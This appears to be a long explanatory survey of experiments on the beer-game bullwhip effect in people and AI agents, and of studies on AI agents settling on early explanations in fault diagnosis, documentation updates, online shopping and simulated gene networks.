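The jump in demand and the delivery delay caused the first shortage, and no order could have prevented it. When the retailer saw an empty shelf, ordering more beer looked like the obvious remedy. Customers bought exactly 8 cases every week after the jump, so they cannot have caused the glut in week 11 or the deeper shortage in week 18. The retailer caused both by not counting the goods already on the way when it placed orders.

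A retailer who orders more in every shortage and nothing in every glut is chasing symptoms. The swings between shortage and glut die out once the retailer counts the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received), even though the delay and demand stay the same, so failing to count it is the root cause.

Few players find this explanation. Most of Sterman's players attributed the swings to outside events, although their own orders caused them. Sterman suspected that this belief keeps people from learning, since someone who blames the customers has no reason to examine their own orders.

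The retailer could test the belief against the sales record, which shows a steady 8. But the wholesaler cannot tell whether the retailer's orders swing because customers are changing their minds or because the retailer is overreacting, since the game doesn't show the wholesaler what customers bought.

### The swings survive known demand

Sterman's players may have had good reason to overreact, since demand had doubled without warning and, for all they knew, would double again. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed this justification by telling every player that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely. They left the statement on the board in large letters throughout the session.

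They also removed other good business reasons for uneven orders. Prices never changed, so no one gained by buying early. There was no fee for placing an order, so players had no reason to combine several orders into one. The factory could brew any amount. Under these conditions, the best policy is to order what the customer has just ordered, which produces no bullwhip effect.

In the first experiment, 44 business students played in teams of four for 48 simulated weeks, without knowing when the game would end. Each earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $20, which depended on the team's costs. The bullwhip effect still appeared, and the students gave too little weight to the supply line. An informal session with 20 members of a logistics managers' association, many of whom already knew the game, produced consistent results.

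Another 44 students then played with everyone's inventory in view. They still undercounted the supply line, so missing stock information cannot be the whole explanation. The swings became smaller, mainly for the firms further from the customer, perhaps because those players could see a shortage building and prepare for the orders that would follow.

Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) retested the benefit of sharing information with research teams at two universities, in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*. According to *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the reduction in swings was statistically significant at Wisconsin-Madison (p = 0.048) but not at Texas at Dallas (p = 0.221). It is therefore less certain that sharing helps people than that the swings occur.

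### Do AI agents count what they have ordered?

Jiang and colleagues gave the game to AI agents, partly to test whether they could stand in for human subjects. They used two models with less capacity for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two with more, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Customers again bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, and the researchers ran each arrangement of agents 32 times, with each run lasting 20 simulated weeks. The agents undercounted the supply line in every arrangement, including those where all four firms used a reasoning model and those where agents could see everyone's stock. Jiang and colleagues report that this result was statistically significant (p < 0.001 throughout), but not what share of the supply line the agents counted.

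Joo and colleagues measured that share in November 2026, with the newest models in any of these studies: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. One model ran all four firms, as separate agents, for 40 days and on 10 demand sequences. The harness showed each agent its supply line every day, so no agent had to remember it. The prompt did not mention the beer game, to make it less likely that a model would recall a well-known exercise.

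The researchers estimated how much an agent's order changed with its stock and with its supply line (units ordered but not yet received), and compared the two. For example, the importer run by Opus 5.5 ordered 0.25 fewer units for each extra unit in stock and 0.21 fewer for each extra unit in its supply line, so it gave its supply line 84% as much weight as its stock.

| Who runs the chain | Share of supply line counted | Cost without a typhoon | Change in expected cost from a typhoon warning |
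|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 100% | 593 | −2 |
| Rule with Sterman's average values | 34% | 1,284 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 1,051 | +169 |

Three of the four models took more of the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received) into account than Sterman's players did, though never all of it. Sonnet 5.5 took 27% of it into account as importer and 13% as wholesaler. As retailer and as factory, it ordered slightly more when more goods were already on the way, although it should have ordered less.

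The last column of the table comes from the main experiment, in which a typhoon threatened to close the port between the factory and the importer for three days. Six days before the possible closure, all four firms received a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing. Four days later, an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. In response, the two fixed rules added the expected shortage to the importer's target stock.

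When the update said that the storm was approaching, most of the agents increased their orders much more than the order-up-to chain did. Over the five days of warnings, that chain ordered 14 extra units, while Terra ordered 12.5, Sol 26, Sonnet 33 and Opus 47. Even retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. For Opus and Sonnet the warning raised costs on all 10 demand sequences, while the smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance.

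Sonnet 5.5 lost the most money, although it did not order the most extra goods. While the port was closing or shut, the other three models ordered less than they would have without a warning, because they had already stocked up. Sonnet ordered 31 units more than it would have without one. Its wholesaler used up the importer's stock, the importer could get no more through the port, and the importer's backlog over the whole run tripled.

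The pattern fits the idea that undercounting makes agents handle a disruption badly, but it rests on four models that also differ in other ways. Joo and colleagues suggest testing this directly by showing each agent the sum of its stock and supply line, minus the backlog, to see whether the losses shrink. They used one wording of the prompt and ran the models at low reasoning effort, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

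### How large are the swings?

Older models produced very large swings in orders. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B on several inventory problems. They divided the spread of each firm's orders by the spread of the orders it received, so a ratio above 1 means the firm amplified the variation. All five models did this in the beer game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite performed worst, with ratios of 19 and 29.

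The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had done best on a simpler problem, in which a shopkeeper orders stock for a single selling period and any unsold stock becomes worthless. People tend to order too close to average demand on this problem, and the other four models did too, to varying degrees, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not. An agent can evidently weigh the cost of too much stock against the cost of too little and still fail when goods arrive late and other firms react.

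We can compare Jiang and colleagues' agents directly with people because the replication teams played with similar rules. Customer demand in this version has a variance of about 6.7. The median variance of orders was 12 for DeepSeek-R1, 14 for GPT-5, 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4.1, compared with 20 and 31 for the people at the two universities. A typical agent's orders were somewhat steadier than a typical person's, or about equally steady.

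The averages give a very different impression, ranging from 29 to 58 for the agents but reaching 8,434 and 1,148 for the people. A few people must have placed enormous orders. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more stable than people, but this is true mainly of the extremes.

An agent's instructions also affect the size of the swings. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had agents play as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking managers. The risk-averse agents, who ordered extra to avoid running out, produced the largest swings, and the risk-neutral ones the smallest. A company that tells its agent never to run out of stock may therefore get more instability.

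With Joo and colleagues' newer models, the bullwhip effect disappeared in normal weather. At every firm, orders varied less on average than customer demand. With Sterman's average values, the variance of orders rose from 0.75 times that of demand at the retailer to 3.76 times at the factory.

Sonnet 5.5 ignored most of its supply line but still ordered smoothly, probably because its α was low. It tried to close less than a tenth of any gap in its stock each day, and a player who reacts that weakly cannot overshoot by much. But ordering this way meant holding more stock, which is why its chain cost 77% more than the order-up-to chain. Small swings therefore do not prove that an agent has understood the delay.

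### The same game, played again

A chain of agents can do well in one game and badly in the next under the same conditions. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the classic 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean, and its worst game cost 8,644. Llama 4 Maverick 17B averaged 4,026, with a standard deviation of 52% and a worst game of 8,912. Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, averaged 1,585, with a standard deviation of 26% and a worst game of 2,847.

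Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". They compared the same firm's orders in the same week of different games. The retailer's orders hardly differed, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks. If an agent orders slightly more in one game than in another, stocks and backlogs differ between the games a few weeks later, and every agent then responds to a different situation.

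Customers cannot have caused this, because they bought the same amounts in every game. Even when Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases a week throughout, the orders still diverged, especially upstream.

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, but results still varied between games. They argue that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods on the way, so the most frequent answer repeats these mistakes. Any randomness that remains after the vote still grows along the chain. Because of this variation, testers can learn little about an agent from its score in a single game.

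### What information sharing and negotiation change

When Jiang and colleagues used the same model at every firm, sharing information about stock reduced the swings for every model tested. Costs also fell, from 751 to 585 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 567 to 412 for GPT-5. In the AIM-Bench tests, sharing cut the two ratios for Qwen-2.5-72B from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11. GPT-4o responded to the shared information by copying its partners' orders, which brought its ratio close to zero. Zhao and colleagues consider this a weakness because an agent that only conforms does not explore better ways of ordering.

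However, Jiang and colleagues changed two things at once. They gave some agents shared information and also told them to make decisions that were best for the whole chain, while they told the other agents only to minimise cost. Some of the improvement may come from the different instructions. For the same reason, the "self-interested" behaviour of the agents without shared information is weak evidence of selfishness.

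Long and colleagues found more mixed results. Telling every firm what customers had bought that week lowered costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied increased GPT-4o mini's reduction to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Data on stock and goods on the way helped little and often made the swings larger.

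That last finding conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models, and customer demand was random in one but jumped from 4 to 8 in the other. Until someone varies these one at a time, the safest conclusion is that knowing current customer demand helps, and that information about stock helps some agents in some settings. It makes sense that knowing customer demand helps, because a wholesaler needs it to tell a change in the market from a retailer's overreaction.

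Negotiation also looks promising. Joo and colleagues cite work by Jannelli and others in which agents that negotiated with each other reduced the bullwhip effect.

Upgrading only one agent is a less reliable remedy. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the weaker agent at one firm other than the retailer with a reasoning model, and the firms shared no information, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. The orders reaching the firm were already distorted, and the stronger model was better at responding to them in its own firm's interest. Using reasoning models at all four firms did lower the chain's total costs.

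### Spending limits and training

Long and colleagues also gave each agent a budget that its orders could not exceed. This lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. In the comparison that gave the 22% saving, the budget also cut the standard deviation of costs from 26% to 12% of the mean and lowered the cost of the worst game by 45%.

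A spending limit contains the damage by blocking an agent's largest panic orders, but the agent still fails to account for orders that have not yet arrived. A limit can still be sensible, particularly when a model's owner does not let customers retrain it. Choosing the limit is difficult, however. Long and colleagues set it at twice total customer demand, which a real company does not know in advance, and a limit that is too tight would prevent an agent from responding to a real increase in demand.

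Training changed how Qwen-3 4B placed orders. The model played many games with random demand, and after each batch the researchers reinforced the orders that had led to lower costs than the other games in the batch. On the classic game, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst result from 2,847 to 1,353, without a spending limit. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A firm can reduce its own costs by creating problems for its neighbours, so the training signal has to include the neighbours' costs too.

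### Where agents beat people

Long and colleagues compared their agents with more than 100 students who played under the same conditions in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Without help, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77% lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower, while older models such as GPT-4o mini had costs about twice as high as the students'. With shared information and spending limits, the three newer models' costs were 50% to 80% lower than the students'. These percentages are approximate, since the first two imply different student averages, of about 6,900 and 5,900. The game also used the famous jump from 4 to 8, which may have been in the models' training data.

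All four models Joo and colleagues tested had lower costs than the ordering rule with Sterman's average values, by 18% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52% for Terra. The rule is a formula for how people order, so this is not a direct comparison with people who played the same game.

None of the four agents beat the order-up-to rule, a formula that needs only one addition and two subtractions. Terra's costs came within 4% of the rule's in normal weather, but the others' were 16% to 77% higher. The researchers gave the rule an advantage by searching for the target stocks that worked best with this demand, while the agents had to find a sensible level themselves.

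## Do AI agents settle on the first plausible explanation?

Finding the fault in a failing website is harder than finding the cause of the swings in the beer game, where anyone who knows the game knows to look at the players' own orders. The website's fault could be in any of dozens of programs, and some of the odd things on the screen have nothing to do with it. When researchers gave AI agents this task, the agents often took the first oddity that could explain the trouble and looked no further. Agents that write documentation or shop online do something similar. It is hard to say how often agents do this, because each study defines premature closure differently and some describe it without counting it.

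### Ninety faults in a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent works on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs an application such as a hotel-booking site or a social network. Each application consists of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over the network. The researchers break something while simulated customers use the application. The 90 problems include a wrong network port, a missing setting and a faulty disk. Some earlier benchmarks produced only symptoms, for instance by dropping network messages, so the agent had no defect to find.

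The agent can read logs (messages that the programs write), metrics (measurements such as processor use) and traces (records of a request's path from program to program). It can also run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis of the cause, and later reports that it has finished the repair. The test therefore records the diagnosis before a failed repair could change it. Nobody tells the agent whether the diagnosis was right.

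A program checks the repair against the state of the live system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what went wrong there and what it affected. A diagnosis passes if at least seven of the answers are yes. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

In half the runs, the researchers added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting or a few requests going missing. Every five minutes the software started two of them at random, and each lasted two minutes. They end on their own, so an agent that tries to repair them wastes time.

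Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for this work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, all of which now have successors. Each agent tried each problem three times in each condition. The table gives percentages of runs, first without distractions and then with them.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair after a correct diagnosis | Repair after a wrong diagnosis |
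|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 | 83.6 → 85.8 | 54.1 → 60.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 | 76.2 → 77.5 | 34.6 → 39.1 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 | 89.2 → 77.0 | 61.5 → 44.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 | 67.9 → 69.9 | 21.7 → 24.6 |

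Distractions lowered the rate of correct diagnosis by about 10 points for three of the four pairs and by 2 points for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. The rate of successful repair hardly changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by 17 points. That agent often ran out of its 30 minutes when there were distractions, which may explain part of the drop.

Agents' repair rates were 25 to 46 points higher after a correct diagnosis than after a wrong one. Some of that difference probably comes from the problems themselves, since a fault that is hard to find may also be hard to fix. In runs without distractions, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In some runs with a wrong diagnosis, it noticed that the failure persisted and tried a new explanation. In others, agents still restored service with a standard remedy but never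 learned the cause.

### The first anomaly becomes the cause

After reading the trajectories, Clark and colleagues call all the agents greedy. They write that an agent always treats the first plausible anomaly as the failure it has to fix, though they give no count. This can still work, because in a system with few other anomalies the first one is often the real fault. That would explain how the best agent reached a correct diagnosis in 73% of runs, and why distractions hurt the agents' performance.

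In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus found another program with a low memory limit and raised the limit, which did not fix the front end. The low limit was an ordinary feature of the application, not one of the added distractions. Claude Code focused instead on the system that collects traces.

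In another problem, the researchers set a wrong password on a database, so a program that depended on it could not log in and crashed. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, again because they had seen low limits. But they had also seen that a simple network check could reach the database while the program's own connection failed, which a rejected password would explain and a lack of memory would not. In one run, the agent repeatedly named the command that sets the password as a possible cause but still submitted the memory explanation.

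In a run on a third problem, a wrong explanation fit the facts well. The researchers had changed a setting so that programs stopped far too often to clear unused memory, and had also limited the programs' computing capacity. The application became slow but did not crash.

1. The agent looked at traces of customers' requests and found a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and the service that supplies profiles.
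2. It saw that the profile service itself finished each request in microseconds.
3. It concluded that the delay had to be in the network between the two.
4. It submitted a precise diagnosis: a rule on the profile service's network connection was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction. Twice 150 is 300, so the explanation matched the measurement.
5. It proposed repairs to this rule, which did not exist. It never looked at the memory setting and never restarted the programs, which they needed in order to recover.

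Listing the network rules would have distinguished between the two explanations. Checking other services would have too, because the memory setting affected all of them, while the imagined rule would have affected only one.

Not every wrong diagnosis in SREGym is a case of premature closure. When the researchers simulated a faulty disk, nine undistracted runs by three agents scored no more than 0.22 out of 1, and none of the diagnoses mentioned that the hardware might be defective. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the way the application handled errors. Clark and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how hardware affects the software running on it. An agent that never thinks of the disk cannot weigh it against other explanations, so the dispute among medical researchers over how much missing knowledge contributes to premature closure applies to agents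 too.

Agents also stopped after finding only part of the explanation. In some problems, a bad setting and a hidden resource limit together kept the system slow. Agents reliably found the bad setting, but none identified both causes. In one run, Codex found the hidden limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect of it.

Distractions did not always do harm. On 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code diagnosed the fault in 51% of runs with distractions and 38% without. Each figure comes from only 39 runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The applications tested also had at most 40 microservices, while a large company runs thousands, and an agent there would meet many more irrelevant anomalies.

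### Attempts to count it

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly early fixation is associated with wrong answers. They gave six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, the alerts from a single fault in a cloud application and asked for three ranked explanations. They read 170 outputs and identified 16 types of reasoning failure. One of these, "anchoring bias", means fixating on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives, which is close to premature closure. Another, failure to update belief, means keeping a hypothesis despite evidence against it.

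GPT-5 then searched 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for these failures, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. When GPT-5 found anchoring in a record, the answer was at least 45% less likely to be correct, a difference of at least 15 percentage points. Only three other failures, including failure to update belief, predicted wrong answers as clearly. Anchoring may not have caused the wrong answers, because a confusing fault might produce both. The models tested were also much weaker than those in the other studies. Still, asking a model for three explanations evidently did not stop it from fixating on one.

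Riddell and colleagues also found that models often did better without alerts from traces. With those alerts, the models tended to follow the chain of calls and ignore other connections, such as which programs shared a computer. Relevant but bulky data can therefore distract a model, much as the harmless disturbances in SREGym did.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a different job, updating a software project's user documentation. The agent receives the project and either a code change or a report that something is missing. It must decide whether the documentation needs a change and, if so, write it. The benchmark tested seven agents using models such as Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best scored 47 out of 100.

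Liu and colleagues describe premature closure as moving from investigation to drafting too soon. They give no single rate for it, but they used the agents' trajectories to trace the causes of problems in 1,267 submissions. In 33% of submissions, the agent missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30%, it stopped searching once it found a page that seemed right to edit, and left other affected pages out of date. In 27%, it decided early that the task was a narrow one, such as a change of name, and ignored evidence that the task was larger. Some submissions fall into more than one group. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents, so they have an interest in showing that general agents fall short.

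Some of these agents searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose. But the search would also have found nothing if someone had forgotten to document the feature, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six models from 2025 in simulated patient interviews. A language model sorted their failures by cause and attributed 291 to premature closure and 348 to poor choice of hypotheses.

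### Stopping the search and committing early

Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the causes of failure and the length of the trajectory, measured in either turns or text processed. An agent that closes prematurely may still run for a long time, because it can stop investigating early and then keep drafting and polishing an incomplete account. Agents also did not work harder on harder tasks, with a correlation of about 0.03 between difficulty and effort.

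The agents in SREGym also investigated before acting. On average, they ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first changed anything, but they may have used many of those commands to examine the wrong component.

An agent can therefore close prematurely in two ways. It can stop searching before it reaches the decisive evidence, as Stratus did when it never opened the front end. It can also commit to an explanation, keep working, and not revise the explanation when it sees the decisive evidence, as happened with the database password. A tester can detect the first from a list of what the agent opened, but has to compare what the agent saw with what it concluded to detect the second.

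*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found a form of premature closure in shopping agents, which accepted a product as the best before comparing it with the others. The researchers built nine simulated online marketplaces and gave each task exactly one best product. Each marketplace had two versions with the same products and the same facts about them, but one version also used eight common sales tactics, including sponsored placement and fees that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and 17.3% with them.

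The largest shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs without the tactics and in none of 50 runs with them. In all of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best. The page number shows where the search ended, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few good options is sensible when the first results are a fair sample, but becomes a weakness when the shop decides what comes first.

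Another experiment shows that search length is only part of the problem. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Agents had already been finding the product in most runs, so its new position must have changed how they judged it.

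In 23 failed runs, the agent found the best product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the customer would pay. Li and colleagues call this premature commitment with unresolved evidence. Often another run of the same task succeeded because the agent got that fact right, so the model could make the comparison.

### Keeping rival explanations open

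If agents settle on one explanation too early, a harness could force them to track several. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, built an agent that does this for faults described on technical forums, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. One part interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. A second keeps a weighted list of possible causes and adds new ones when an answer supports them. A third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause or distinguish between two possible causes.

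If the first part suspects the pump's pressure switch and the second suspects the capacitor that helps the motor start, the third might ask whether the motor hums or is silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch. Even if the first two parts agree, the agent keeps asking until it has challenged every rival explanation or asked 20 questions.

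After each informative answer, the agent adjusts the weights:

new weight = old weight × fit with the answer ÷ sum of these products over all causes

A single answer can change the relative weight of two causes by a factor of two at most. In an invented example, a blocked pipe starts with a weight of 0.5, the switch with 0.3 and the capacitor with 0.2. The user reports that the pump runs normally once it has started, which fits the switch and the capacitor twice as well as the blocked pipe. Doubling their weights gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 when rescaled to add up to 1. The switch now has the highest weight, but the blocked pipe is still a possible cause.

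This agent scored 79.2 out of 100 for its final diagnoses on 100 cases, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model and another program playing the user. An agent that reasoned and asked questions without the extra parts scored 72.8, and one that answered at once scored 67.3. The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, but the advantage also appeared with GPT-5.6 Terra (6 points) and Claude Sonnet 5 (8 points). When Marozzo and Liò removed the challenges to the leading cause, the score fell to 74.0. Removing the weight adjustments lowered it only to 78.5, so they contributed little.

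An agent can list several possible causes and still choose poorly among them. The agent would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best cause on its list. Tree of Thoughts, another method, explores many lines of reasoning in parallel and listed an average of 21 causes per case. Picking the best of them each time would have scored 84.0, but its actual choices scored 61.5, lower than the agent that answered at once. Marozzo and Liò note that part of this gap may be unavoidable because the user sometimes cannot supply the observation that would decide between two causes.

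Li and colleagues tried a different remedy, a harness that makes the shopping agent write down the user's requirements before it starts browsing. The harness also offers a tool that the agent can call before buying, to justify that it has searched enough and to check for missing facts. In the largest shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 80% of 15 runs with the harness. With only written instructions to search widely and verify, it did so in 13%, although in the smaller shop these instructions made it work nearly as long as the harness did. With the checking tool alone, it did so in 67%, partly because agents searched more widely before they called the tool. The remedy's effect depends on the model, as the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4% with the same harness on smaller shopping tasks, and 23% after further training.

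### Harnesses that close too early

A harness can also cause premature closure. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published agents with three simple harnesses on 90 faults from public collections of cloud failures. The published agents' programmers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, for example through standard procedures or a vote among several roles. The simple harnesses left the reasoning to the model, and two of them also let it choose what to read. The tests used three mid-range models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, though not every agent ran on all three. The simple harnesses named a true cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, and the published agents in 16% to 53%.

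One case shows how a fixed procedure can lead an agent to stop at the symptom. In an online shop, the shopping-cart program could no longer reach the inventory program. Because the inventory program received no requests, it reported no errors, while the cart reported many. All the agents in this comparison used GPT-6 Luna. One published agent followed a general procedure that never reads logs, and named the cart as the cause in its first round. Another followed the chain of calls from the alarm and also stopped at the cart, because it examined only calls that a program had received.

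The same model did better with a simple harness that let it write its own database queries. It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines in which the cart's connections to the inventory program had failed. It then checked the inventory program's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and named the right cause. Whether the model stopped early thus depended on the software around it.

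Bi and colleagues caution that this is a single case, and that nobody has yet tested whether removing the fixed steps from one of the published agents improves it. They also had to rebuild three of the five agents from descriptions. The SREGym results support the same conclusion. With the same model and no distractions, Claude Code's diagnosis rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the purpose-built Stratus.

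The extra structure that helped with the water pumps makes the agent look for evidence against its leading explanation. The fixed procedures that hurt the cloud agents instead determine which evidence the model sees, and can leave out important evidence. Bi and colleagues suggest offering such procedures to the model as optional guidance.

### A stronger model or more thinking

When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 18 points in the Codex harness and 14 in the database harness, while the share of components examined fell from 16% and 21%, respectively, to 12% in both. When they instead kept the same model and raised its reasoning effort, the agents examined more components and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. Examining few components therefore doesn't prove premature closure, since a good investigator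 may need only a few.

More thinking helped the shopping agents much more than it helped the agents looking for a broken component. In the general shop, with about 70 products per task and all the sales tactics active, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs at low effort and 90% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 12% at low effort to 50% at medium, then stopped improving. Shopping may benefit more because a shopper has to compare many products and can use the extra effort to make comparisons it would otherwise skip, while an agent that has already seen the broken component gains nothing by inspecting ten more. In the largest shop, however, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 runs with the tactics active, even at high effort.

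## Do AI agents treat symptoms and leave the cause in place?

AI agents often repair a system without finding out what was wrong. In SREGym, they restored some websites after blaming the wrong program. It is hard to trace why they went wrong on a live website, because nobody knows what every command they didn't run would have shown. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation whose equations they know. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues built such a simulation in *LUCA* (2026) and used it in a companion study, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), to find where the agents' reasoning fails.

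### A hidden fault in an invented organism

Each system in LUCA is an imaginary organism with 20 genes. The genes raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals act on them, and together they determine three measurable traits. The researchers made up all the names, so a model cannot answer from its knowledge of real biology. The program recalculates every gene's activity with the same formula until the values settle:

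activity = σ(β × (weighted sum of the genes' activities + signals + bias))

One gene activates another when the weight is positive and inhibits it when the weight is negative. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. The program also adds a little random noise.

Every faulty organism has exactly one fault: a gene stuck at high activity, a gene stuck at low activity, or a signal that is always on. The fault pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments. In each one it can block genes, boost them to the maximum, reduce them partly or switch on signals, and then read the traits. It must then name the faulty component and the kind of fault, and cannot change its answer afterwards. It can try repairs only after it has answered, because otherwise it could try repairs until one worked and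 infer the diagnosis from that.

An invented example shows how a repair can work without a correct diagnosis. Suppose a trait equals 0.5 + 0.4 × (A − B), where A and B are the activities of two genes. Both are normally 0.5, and the trait is healthy between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is stuck at 1, the trait is 0.7. If B is stuck at 0, it is also 0.7. An agent can distinguish these faults by boosting A to 1, because the trait stays at 0.7 if A is stuck and rises to 0.9 if B is. But if A is stuck and the agent wrongly blames B and boosts it to 1, the trait still returns to 0.5. The agent has compensated for the fault without identifying it, and A remains stuck.

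### The diagnosis–repair gap

The diagnosis–repair gap is the share of cases in which an agent restores the system minus the share in which it names the true cause. Gogleva and colleagues tested seven language models and three simple programs on 20 organisms at each of three difficulty levels. The table gives the results for medium difficulty.

| Agent | Diagnosis (%) | Repair (%) | Gap (points) |
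|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| CausalSweep (program) | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| Heuristic (program) | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Random (program) | 7.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

(An agent that named the right component but the wrong kind of fault earned half credit for diagnosis.)

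CausalSweep has the formula but not the weights, and it blocks and boosts every gene in turn. The heuristic program blocks each gene once and treats their effects as additive. The random program runs no experiments. Doing nothing would score 15% for repair, because in three organisms the abnormal trait was close enough to the healthy range for noise to move it inside.

The heuristic program's 70% score suggests that repairs are fairly easy to find in these organisms. Several genes affect each trait, so there are several ways to correct it, even though only one component is at fault. The gap between the two scores can also mislead readers who don't see the scores themselves. GPT-4o has the smallest gap because it hardly repaired anything.

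The figures are imprecise because each level had only 20 organisms. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's diagnosis score runs from 31% to 79%. Opus scored 70% on the easy organisms and 35% on the hard ones, though it still repaired 94% of the hard ones. All seven models now have successors, and Gogleva and colleagues warn that a new run may give different numbers because they have since fixed software problems that affected some results.

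### More experiments and missing evidence

When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, they found no clear sign that agents misdiagnosed because they investigated too little. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median led to a correct diagnosis in 26% of cases, and those with fewer in 29%. Testing a larger share of the genes made no clear difference either. Across models, however, those that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, with averages ranging from 7 experiments for GPT-4o to 24 for Opus.

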